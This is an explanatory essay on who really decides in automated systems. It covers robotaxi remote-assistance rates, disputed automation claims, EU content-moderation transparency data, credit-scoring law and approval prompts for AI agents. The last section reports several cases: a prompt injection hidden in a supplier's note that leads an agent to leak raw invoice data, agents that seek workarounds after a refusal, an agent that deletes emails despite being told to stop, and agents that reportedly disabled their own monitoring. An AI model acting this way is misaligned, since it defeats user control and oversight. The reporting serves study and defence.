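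May Mobility said that its intervention rate keeps changing as the technology improves and that the industry has no standard way of counting, so the numbers "could be misleading". It also called them confidential. Interiano, writing for Aurora, said only that the frequency "varies" and that the company is confident in its procedures, and offered a private briefing. Nuro said that a detailed public answer could create security weaknesses or reveal proprietary information. Tesla did not answer the question and ended its letter with a general appeal to trade secrets. Motional and Zoox gave no rate and no specific reason for withholding it, although Motional supplied a different statistic.

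The companies were hardly more open about failures. Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo called the information confidential, five weeks after its remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with NHTSA, whose narratives it does not redact. Those reports would mention a remote assistant's part in a crash, but they would not include a case like Austin, where there was no collision.

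Markey's office replied that cars that often need help "rely heavily on human intervention", even if nobody is driving them remotely, and that this undermines the companies' claims of autonomy. The office criticized Tesla most, partly because Tesla's staff can take over the driving and partly because it sells a product called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant human supervision.

In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the whole industry, Markey (2026) conceded that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. That means a high rate of assistance isn't in itself evidence of danger, though it may be evidence that a company has oversold its software.

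On 31 March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he would "soon" introduce a bill with standards for the location and qualifications of remote assistants, limits on delay, and "robust reporting requirements". He seems not to have introduced it by mid-June, when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) listed his work on vehicle safety. The list included the March report and two older bills but no bill on remote assistance. One of the older bills is the AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) had announced five days before he wrote to the companies. It would make them report miles driven, unplanned stoppages and injuries, none of which is a count of requests.

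### One log, four rates

May Mobility is right that the industry has no common definition, and the choice makes a large difference. The hypothetical log below covers one robotaxi over 240 miles.

| Request | Answer | What the ADS did | What it would have done without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van is blocking the lane | None; the van left | Drove on | The same |
| There is an object in the road | None; it was a bag and blew away | Drove on | The same |
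| Is this pedestrian about to cross? | None; the pedestrian walked off | Drove on | The same |
| The lane lines are unclear | None; the ADS worked them out | Drove on | The same |
| Which lane do the cones close? | "The left one" | Accepted the answer and kept right | Kept right |
| Is this lorry parked? | "Yes" | Accepted the answer and went round | Gone round ten seconds later |
| How do I get past these roadworks? | A path drawn on the screen | Rejected it and found its own path | Found its own path |
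| May I use the shoulder? | "Yes" | Accepted the answer and used the shoulder | Waited for field staff |

The car sent eight requests in 240 miles, or one every 30 miles. People answered four of them, one every 60 miles, and the ADS accepted three of the answers, one every 80 miles. Only one answer, the permission to use the shoulder, changed what the car did, so people changed its behaviour once in 240 miles. A critic could truthfully report the rate of requests, while the car's maker could truthfully report a rate of intervention one eighth as high.

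The fourth rate comes closest to answering "who decided?", but it is the hardest to produce. It depends on the last column, which none of the seven companies mentions recording, and it needs a rule for when a delay counts as a different outcome. The assistant who confirmed that the lorry was parked saved the car ten seconds. If a ten-second delay counts, the fourth rate doubles to one in 120 miles.

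Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a request. A total that includes Waymo's checks on whether cabins are clean is a poor measure of how often cars need help with driving. The rate also depends on where the cars drive. A company that moved half its fleet from city streets to quiet suburbs would probably see its requests per mile fall, even with the same software.

Despite these problems, companies should still publish figures, but they should publish more than one and say how each is defined. Markey's office should also recognize the need for these distinctions, since it says companies refused to disclose how often remote staff "intervene", and a count of requests alone would have exaggerated that.

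### Motional's 90 percent and 6 percent

Unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 percent of all Motional's interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now. These shares don't show how many interactions there were in either year, so the fall doesn't mean that the cars need fifteen times less help.

Suppose that in 2022 the cars had 1,000 remote interactions per 10,000 miles, 900 of them about obstacles. Three very different histories would all produce the later figure of 6 percent:

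| Interactions per 10,000 miles | Obstacles | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2022 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Now, if everything else is unchanged | 6 | 100 | 106 |
| Now, if the total is unchanged | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Now, if obstacles are unchanged | 900 | 14,100 | 15,000 |

The need for help has fallen by almost 90 percent in the first history, stayed the same in the second, and risen fifteenfold in the third. The third is far-fetched, especially since Motional credits its progress to better lane changes and avoidance, which should reduce the number of obstacle requests. The first may well be close to the truth, but Motional would have needed to give one more number, the total, to show it.

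### What staffing reveals

Staff numbers may be an imperfect substitute for data that companies don't disclose on how often people intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes "a small army of human overseers" behind the robotaxis. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time, supporting more than 4 million miles of driving a week.

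Waymo's cars together drive about 23,800 miles an hour, averaged over the week. If each session took 30 seconds and all 70 assistants handled one after another without a pause, each assistant would handle 120 sessions an hour, for a total of 8,400. That would be one session for every 2.8 miles, or roughly three and a half per trip at about 400,000 paid trips a week.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. If assistants were busy only a tenth of the time, they would handle one session every 28 miles. Some of the 70 also belong to the Event Response Team, which has other duties. A company also needs spare staff for bad days, as the power cut in San Francisco showed, so many of them are probably waiting on an ordinary day.

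The ceiling also depends on how long sessions are assumed to last. The same 70 people could handle slightly more than one session per mile if each took ten seconds, but only one every 11 miles if each took two minutes. Waymo says that an interaction "typically lasts only seconds", which doesn't narrow the range much.

Staffing limits how many requests people can answer but not how many the cars can send. If the cars resolved nine in ten requests before an assistant spent any time on them, they could send ten times as many requests as the staff could handle.

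### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis, is the only large American operator whose intervention rates became public. In November 2023, a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, The New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied in an online forum that the newspaper's figure was how often the cars started a session. He wrote that the cars often did so before they were sure they needed help, and resolved many of the sessions themselves before a person had looked. He said the cars received remote assistance for 2 to 4 percent of their driving time. Cruise also told CNBC that its cars started a session every four to five miles and that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

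Both sides could have been right about the same fleet. One help session every four or five miles sounds like constant supervision, even if the sessions take up only 2 to 4 percent of the time. The staffing figures differ just as much because the newspaper counted all operations workers, while Cruise counted only remote assistants.

Cruise's numbers also allow a rough check of the staffing method. If each car needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time, one assistant covering 15 to 20 cars would have been busy for between 30 and 80 percent of a shift. An outsider who assumed that assistants were always busy would therefore have overestimated the amount of help, perhaps by a factor of three.

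These figures are three years old and come from a company that was defending itself at the time, so they don't indicate how often Waymo's cars need help today. They show that an operator can publish a rate when it wants to, and that people will misunderstand the first published number unless the company explains what it counts.

### From disengagements to immobilisations

For years the best-known American statistic on self-driving cars was California's count of disengagements. Companies testing cars in the state had to report every year how many miles the cars had driven in autonomous mode, how often that mode had to be disengaged, and why. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed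 or because safe operation required the test driver to take over at once. In a car without a driver, it was a deactivation for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

This definition excluded remote assistance, because the ADS stays on while a person advises it. A car could receive a hundred answers from remote staff in a day and have no disengagements to report. The reporting requirement also applied only to companies with a testing permit. Once a company had a permit for commercial deployment, it no longer had to file these reports for that service, so the reports provided the least information about the cars the public used.

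The count also created a poor incentive, because a company's figures were worse when a cautious test driver took over early than when a driver waited to see whether the car would handle the situation.

California dropped the reports on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the change as a move to "new safety metrics". Companies that are testing or running a commercial service must now report total miles, system failures and *vehicle immobilisations*. Those that are testing must also report hard braking. Both groups must submit crash reports.

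Judging by the Assembly committee's summary, the new reports do not include a count of remote assistance requests. The closest measure is immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, either at the scene or remotely. The company must report how long the car stood there, whether it blocked emergency vehicles, and what people had tried before someone drove it. The committee notes that, until now, the DMV knew of such stops only from social media and the news.

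So California will learn about stuck cars only when remote assistance fails to free them. On the day of the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops. People had to move the car in fewer than 4 percent of them, so at most 63 could have met the new definition. Cars that waited at dark intersections for an answer and then moved would not count.

The rules would not have covered the wrong answer in Austin either, because the car was never immobilised, its systems had not failed as the rules define failure, and there was no crash.

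California's regulators have written a precise definition of a hard-braking event. It is a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, with the car slowing by more than 5 metres per second every second for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. A request for remote assistance should be easier to define, since the car sends it as a discrete message. Regulators could therefore write the standard that May Mobility complains is missing.

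Congress has got furthest with driverless trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a bill that the House transport committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May. Despite the title, the full House had not yet voted. The bill would have the Department of Transportation formalise NHTSA's present order on crash reporting. A new committee that includes industry, labour, insurers and safety advocates would then recommend standards for data collection and limits on how many trucks one remote person may be responsible for. Sensible limits will be hard to set without data on how often trucks request help and how long each request takes.

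### Human work sold as automation

Robotaxi companies admit that people help their cars remotely but refuse to say how often. With other products, the question has been whether they were really automated.

The most extreme accusation concerns Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors after telling them that the app used AI and needed people only in unusual cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued him. Prosecutors alleged that the app automated effectively none of its purchases and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the checkout forms by hand. They also accused Saniger of hiding the automation rate from investors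 and most of the staff. No court had tested these allegations when the authorities brought them.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders, and advertised that it handled more than 95 percent of them without human intervention. In late 2023 the company disclosed that off-site staff, in places such as the Philippines, helped with more than 70 percent of orders. Both figures can be true only if the first counted only intervention by the restaurant's own employees. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors about how much human help the product needed and whose technology its early units ran on. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

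Amazon and The Information gave conflicting accounts of how often people reviewed purchases made through Amazon's Just Walk Out system. Shoppers pick up what they want and leave, and the system uses cameras and shelf sensors to calculate the bill. In April 2024 The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India were helping, and that in 2022 they had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon disputed this, saying that the staff mostly labelled video to train the system and checked only a small minority of purchases, when the software could not determine what someone had taken.

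Some of that dispute may be about definitions. A count of "reviews" could include both correcting a bill before the shopper receives it, which changes the outcome, and labeling the same video a week later, which changes only how the software will behave in future. Amazon could have settled the matter by publishing the two numbers separately, but it didn't.

The problem is greater with humanoid robots, because a person may be supplying the movements as well as the judgement. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Tesla did not announce from the stage that people were helping to operate them remotely, although at least one robot's voice told a guest that a human was assisting it. Press reports soon confirmed the remote operation. Tesla was demonstrating the robots, not selling them, but some of the audience were investors trying to judge how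 advanced they were.

The robotics company 1X was more candid when it began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot, NEO, a year later. It told buyers that its staff could operate the robot remotely, with the owner's agreement, for chores it had not yet learned. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before the launch, a person was controlling everything it did. Buyers could know what they were paying for, though they may think it a poor bargain or not want a stranger seeing their kitchen through the robot's cameras.

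In the Nate and Presto cases, the authorities objected to what the companies had told investors about the human labour, not to the labour itself. By that standard, a robotaxi company that admits to using remote assistants but doesn't disclose how often they intervene has not deceived anyone, though its investors and passengers cannot check how autonomous the service is. A company that published a figure for its autonomy would take more legal risk, which may be one reason all seven companies were so vague.

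### Would publishing the rates help?

A city that knew how often robotaxis ask for help at dark traffic signals could have worked out before December 2025 how a large power cut would affect them. Investors could use such figures to judge whether staff costs will fall as a fleet grows. If a company calculated its rate the same way every year, the rate would also show whether its software is becoming more independent, which Motional's percentages only appear to do.

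If newspapers ranked operators by miles per request, companies might try to improve their numbers, and the easiest way is to raise the threshold at which their cars request help. Waymo's cars currently send requests even in some cases where they could confidently proceed, and the company would cut those extra checks first. The request rate also doesn't count mistakes like those in Phoenix, where the cars didn't ask for help because they never recognised the closure signs.

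The rate of outcome-changing interventions is a better measure but has the same weakness, since a car that never requests help can't receive an answer that changes the outcome. To correct for this, someone has to count the requests that the cars *should* have sent. A company or an auditor could have trained reviewers watch recordings of a random sample of drives without requests and note how often the car should, in their view, have stopped and requested help. This would be slow and expensive, and reviewers would disagree about some scenes. But without it, a falling request rate could mean either that the software has improved or that it more often fails to request help when it should.

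Companies should also report separately how often remote assistants give wrong answers. In Austin, the car was right to ask for help, but the answer it got was wrong. A regulator who saw only the request rate would have counted the request against the car and learned nothing about the wrong answer.

The trade-secret argument has some force against publishing figures by city and hour, because a competitor could use them to work out where a rival's software struggles, but it is much weaker against publishing a few national figures a year. Regulators could also receive the details in confidence, as NHTSA already does with parts of its crash reports, and publish only the totals. Several of the companies have offered Markey's office private briefings, so they evidently accept that some outsiders may see more than the public does.

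A useful annual report would give the four rates from the log with their definitions, the share of answers that proved wrong, the average and slowest response times, and the result of the search for missed requests. If regulators can get only one of these, they should insist on the share of wrong answers that the cars acted on. It would be a better measure of safety than the request rate, which is the easiest to collect, and no company could improve it just by programming its cars to request help less often.

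## Who decides when a platform removes a post?

Each time an online platform in the EU removes or restricts a post, it must publicly state whether the decision was automated. Robotaxi companies keep similar information secret. In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion of these statements from 367 platforms over six months. Platforms had marked 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated. A person supposedly played some part in the other 57 percent, but the figure doesn't show how large a part, because people and software can affect what happens to a post at several points.

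### One post from upload to appeal

Suppose a fishmonger uploads a video of herself gutting a tuna. The platform's software first compares the video's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from banned material, a method called matching. If it finds a match, it removes the video immediately. Whoever added the original to the list, perhaps years earlier, in effect decided to remove every later copy.

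Her video is new, so it goes to a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The classifier gives it a score of 0.83 for graphic violence. The platform's managers have set two thresholds. The platform removes anything that scores 0.95 or more, leaves up anything below 0.60, and sends the rest to human reviewers. The managers have never seen the video of the tuna, but the platform would have removed it already if they had set the upper threshold at 0.80, and would have left it up if they had set the lower one at 0.85.

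*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. The system accepts the model's label only when the score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and people label everything in between. The labels serve partly as training data for the models that remove videos, and don't remove videos directly. A wrong label can therefore later contribute to the removal of a video that the labeller never saw.

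Software also controls the queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) analyses a process in which an AI model classifies each new post, determines whether it joins the queue for human review, and picks the next post when a reviewer becomes free. If the fishmonger's video never reaches the front of the queue, the software's classification stands. The managers who chose the number of reviewers could have prevented that, much as Waymo's managers could have shortened the wait at San Francisco's dark intersections.

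The video reaches a reviewer, who works for a contractor and applies the platform's written policy. The policy bans footage of exposed internal organs and makes no exception for food. The reviewer can see that the video is harmless but removes it because the policy requires it. The click changes the outcome, since the video would stay up if the reviewer clicked "keep". However, only the people who wrote the policy have the authority to make an exception for fish.

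The fishmonger can appeal. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to decide them solely by automated means. A platform may therefore remove a post without human involvement, but it must involve a person if the user complains. Human review helps if the classifier made a mistake, but much less if the policy is at fault, because the reviewer will apply the same policy. She could also go to an outside dispute settlement body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

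Some communities let reviewers make more of these choices. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes how volunteer moderators on Reddit write their own rules for a bot that reports or deletes comments containing certain words. The paper proposes that moderators similarly specify in advance when to trust an AI model. The moderators who review the difficult cases would then also choose which cases the software handles alone.

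### What the platform must state about automation

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that restricts someone's content must send that person a *statement of reasons*. The statement must include "information on the use made of automated means in taking the decision" (as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Platforms must also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to the Commission's public database.

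The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the format. One required field records whether automated means detected the content ("yes" or "no"). Another records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Separating detection from decision is useful because it distinguishes a post that software found and a person removed from one that software both found and removed.

The schema lists the value "partially automated" without defining it. The same value could apply when a reviewer checks and confirms every removal the software proposes, and when a reviewer removes one image and software then removes 40,000 copies that no person has looked at.

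Even a precise definition would not show how the reviewer worked. Two reviewers might each receive 100 posts that the software has flagged. One studies them and keeps ten up, while the other removes all 100 without looking. Every removal by either reviewer could have the same entry in the database. The ten posts that stayed up would be the only evidence of the first reviewer's independence, but platforms don't file statements about posts they leave up. So nobody can calculate from the database how often reviewers disagree with the software.

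The database leaves out other information an investigator would want. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it doesn't contain the moderated content, although researchers may be able to get that separately. It also has no fields for the classifier's score, the threshold or the time the reviewer spent on the post. Recording the content's language is optional, and *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of the database's first 100 days, found that none of the eight social media platforms it covered did so. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a reviewer was able to read the post.

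*Record Sufficiency* (2026) applies ten questions about decision records to the format. It considered marking the format down for not naming the role or body that decided, but gave it full marks on that question because it names the platform. That is reasonable if the purpose is to know who must answer for the decision, but readers who want to know who made it need at least the role, such as "contracted reviewer" or "policy team". A platform could publish that without revealing anyone's identity.

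### Error rates for software but not for reviewers

Platforms must also publish transparency reports with totals. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, and the largest platforms' first reports using it cover July to December 2025. The template has one row for measures taken solely by automated means and another for measures taken without automation. It has no row for partly automated measures, although the database has a value for them.

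One of its columns is also ambiguous. The heading refers to measures taken "after detection with solely automated means", but according to the instructions, the column is for measures taken solely using automated means. If software finds every post and a person makes every decision, the platform could report all of its measures in this column if it follows the heading, or none if it follows the instructions.

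The reports must give three measures of how well the automated systems work. *Accuracy* is the share of the software's classifications that are correct, *precision* is the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the results. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 and a recall of 0.52, so its software missed almost half the violations. For ordinary user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 and a recall of 0.0015.

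Such figures can both be correct because most posts break no rules. If 1 post in 100 is a violation, software that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate but has a recall of 0, so the accuracy figure is almost useless to a reader. Precision is more relevant to the fishmonger, because low precision means that the platform's software flags many posts that break no rules.

The template covers how many moderators a platform has and which languages they know, but not how often human reviewers are wrong. YouTube listed 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining the term. Platforms also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints, but not whether software or a person made the original decisions. Separate reversal counts for software and people would have allowed a rough comparison of their mistakes.

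The error rates may also be unreliable, because platforms often judge the right answer by a reviewer's verdict. If the reviewer saw the software's label first and went along with it, the software will seem more accurate than it is.

### What the database shows, platform by platform

Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed for the second half of 2025, then compared them with the companies' own reports. TikTok reported fully automated detection and decisions in 91 percent of its statements, while X marked almost no decisions as automated. Pinterest reported non-automated detection and partially automated decisions in 99 percent of its statements. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, reported no fully automated decisions.

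These patterns have barely changed since the audit of late 2023, which covered 353 million statements from the same platforms. TikTok's figure was then 92 percent, Pinterest's was 98 percent, and X reported no automation. Of the other three platforms, YouTube had fully automated 28 percent of its decisions. LinkedIn used software to find 64 percent of the posts it restricted but left the decisions about them to people, and 74 percent of Snapchat's statements mentioned no automation.

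This comparison does not reliably rank the platforms by how much they rely on people. X's statements describe decisions made without automation on the day users created the posts, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Meta's statements contradict its own reports. For part of 2023, Meta reported automatically removing about 94 percent of the content it took down on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram. Those shares fit the database only if one counts fully and partially automated decisions together.

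Pinterest's case is similar, because its latest report shows very high levels of solely automated moderation. One possible explanation is that a person decides to remove an image and software then removes the copies. Pinterest could record this as "partially automated" in the database, but in the report it would have to choose one of the template's two rows. If this is what happens, both entries describe the same work, and neither shows that one human judgement may have decided thousands of cases.

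The platforms' totals don't match either. The table shows how many measures platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms and conditions. These counts should be the same in both places.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Measures in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
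| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

For user content, YouTube reported about 176 times as many measures as it filed statements. For advertisements, the two totals nearly match, but the shares of automated decisions differ widely. So even when a platform seems to count the same decisions in both places, it may describe the human role differently in each.

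Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate, or whether the mismatches come from errors, different counting rules or different readings of the law. They recommend explicit definitions of solely, partially and non-automated moderation. These definitions would help, but the platforms supply both sources, and a decision missing from both would still go unnoticed. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), an earlier proposal, would also check both sources against the platforms' internal data. That comparison is more important for establishing who decided, because internal logs could show what the reviewer saw and how long the review took.

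### When producing a score counts as deciding

European data protection law has had to settle how much human involvement it takes for a decision to no longer count as automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents.

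A literal reading would make Article 22 easy to avoid. A company could have software produce a score and an employee click "confirm", so that a person formally made each decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

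The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The national court had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding about how the banks behaved. The court also worried about a gap in protection. People have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made.

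The ruling extends Article 22 to companies that produce scores for others to use, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes. It also treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it. In a later case, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, according to the CJEU. The court ruled that people in this position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in the text reproduced by IDPC, Malta's data protection authority.

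This reasoning covers the fishmonger only if her loss is serious enough. Removing one video would probably not affect her as seriously as Article 22 requires, but losing an account through which she sells most of her fish might. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, says in its guidelines on the DSA that even showing people particular content through a recommender system could be a "decision" under Article 22, notably where the consequences are serious.

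A large platform usually runs its own classifier, so there is no separate company like SCHUFA. The legal question is then whether the platform's own decision was "solely" automated, despite the reviewer's click. The ruling is more directly relevant when a website gets its scores from an outside service. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* mentions that The New York Times and the comment service Disqus reportedly used one called Perspective API, which rates comments. If a website's moderators removed nearly everything such a service rated as toxic, the service could be making decisions in the ruling's sense, provided the removals affected people seriously enough.

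### When is human involvement meaningful?

EU data protection authorities addressed token human involvement before SCHUFA, in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The reviewer in the tuna case could reject the software's label but not the rule, so had only partial authority. A competent reviewer must also be able to understand the post's language, and needs time to consider the data.

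A high rate of agreement with the software, like a low causal share, can come from a careful reviewer or from one who never looks at the post. SCHUFA's phrase "in almost all cases" would apply to both. The two differ in whether they would have reached the same verdict without the software's label.

Research is mixed on how readily people defer to automated advice. *Power Echoes* (2026) summarises earlier findings that moderators rely too much on algorithmic suggestions, which weakens their independent thinking and makes their judgements closely match the AI's. It also notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention. But in Douer and Meyer's experiment with rectangles, students with a hard task and an accurate aid followed it too little. This is probably weak evidence about moderators who must clear a long queue of disturbing posts, because they have much stronger reasons than the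 students did to accept the AI's label and move on.

A platform could measure how much its reviewers defer to the software by hiding the software's label on a random half of the posts. If reviewers removed 80 percent of the posts without a label and 97 percent of those with one, the label would account for 17 percentage points, or more than one in six of the removals made with it. The platform would need experts to judge the disputed posts, without seeing the software's label or the reviewer's decision, to learn whether the label made reviewers more accurate or only more likely to agree with the software. It could also add posts that the software is known to have misjudged to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

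Some systems guard against reviewers deferring to the model. In the short-video system, some videos get two reviews, and the model can never form a majority by itself. The system also checks samples of automatically accepted labels at the same rate as samples of human labels, because a label that nobody reviews can be as wrong as one that a tired person has approved.

### Language models as reviewers

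Since 2025, platforms have increasingly used software instead of people to review flagged posts. Classifiers have long done the flagging, but large language models can also read a written policy and apply it to a post, which used to be the human reviewer's job. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites Meta as saying in June 2026 that AI already did half of its content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta aims to pass 90 percent for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (MediaPost, 2026) describes the change as rerouting requests for human review to language models.

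Staff and management disagree about the results. In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their people, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). They also said that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10 percent more violations.

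Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages, and a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more in some languages. For example, the model that labels short videos wrongly flagged 13.2 percent of acceptable videos in the language group where it performed worst, against a comparison figure of 8.6 percent. Meta could answer its employees' complaint by publishing its comparison with human reviewers separately for each language.

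The job also exposes reviewers to violent and abusive material all day, which is a good argument for using fewer of them. Heer concludes that human and AI moderation both have serious problems, and that Meta's size makes those problems worse.

When a language model does the reviewing, the human part of the decision belongs to the people who write the policy, choose the model and check samples of its work. If the model applies the policy as written, a policy writer who adds the words "except food preparation" could restore the tuna video and thousands like it within hours, which is more influence than any reviewer had. But the statement of reasons has no field for that influence, so the fishmonger would learn only that the decision was automated.

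Meta reported no fully automated decisions for Facebook or Instagram in the second half of 2025. Language models now do half or more of the reviews, so if Meta labels its decisions accurately, a large share of those made in 2026 should be labeled fully automated. If the share stays at zero, either people still take part in every removal, or Meta is using "partially automated" for decisions that no person has looked at.

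## Who decides when an AI agent acts with a person's approval?

When an AI agent asks for permission and its user clicks "approve", the user seems to have decided. The click usually changes the outcome, because the agent would otherwise have waited. But users often can't tell from the prompt what they are approving, and many stop reading the prompts after a while.

### One task, from instruction to result

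An agent works through *tool calls*, requests to other programs to perform actions such as reading a file or sending an email. Some calls trigger an approval prompt. Others run under a *standing permission*, approval the user gave in advance for a whole class of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices. The table adds a standing permission and a second agent to this example.

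| Step | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Receives the task | Writes "Reconcile the invoices and send the auditor summary totals only" |
| Plan | Proposes to read the invoices, match them to payments, write a report and send it | Skims the plan and approves it |
| Reading | Opens the invoice files | Nothing, because of a standing permission from last month |
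| Delegation | Passes the report to a second agent, which opens a supplier's note with hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv | Nothing, because the same permission covers the folder |
| Sending | Asks "Send report.csv to the auditor?" | Clicks "approve" |
| Result | Sends the auditor the raw rows | Believes that only totals went out |

Everything in the final prompt looks fine. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The action is forbidden only because of what the second agent put in the file, which the prompt doesn't show.

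On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the click, the supplier's note and the second agent's copying each score 1, because removing any one of them would have kept the rows private. The user had the authority to refuse but not much reason to. They could have opened the file first, which is fair to expect of someone sending accounts to an outsider, though less so if it is the fortieth prompt of the day.

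The standing permission is harder to assess. Without it, the agent would have asked before writing report.csv, and the user would probably have approved that too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how such permissions usually work. The software first blocks anything that matches a "deny" rule, then runs anything that matches an "allow" rule, and sends everything else to a person. Whoever wrote the "allow" rule approved a type of action, perhaps weeks earlier, without seeing the particular case it would apply to.

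An approval prompt can also fail to show what a single step will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with a few reports in both groups.

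An agent can overstep while doing its assigned task, sometimes without exceeding its permissions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given access to but did more than the practitioners had asked. In October 2026 OpenAI said that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

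Refusing an agent's request can also rule out less than the user thinks. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a refusal, so refusing one command doesn't necessarily prevent its result. Written instructions are no safer if nothing enforces them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and kept going when told to stop.

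### How closely do users watch their agents?

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published a study of this in February 2026. The study drew on millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent, as Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports.

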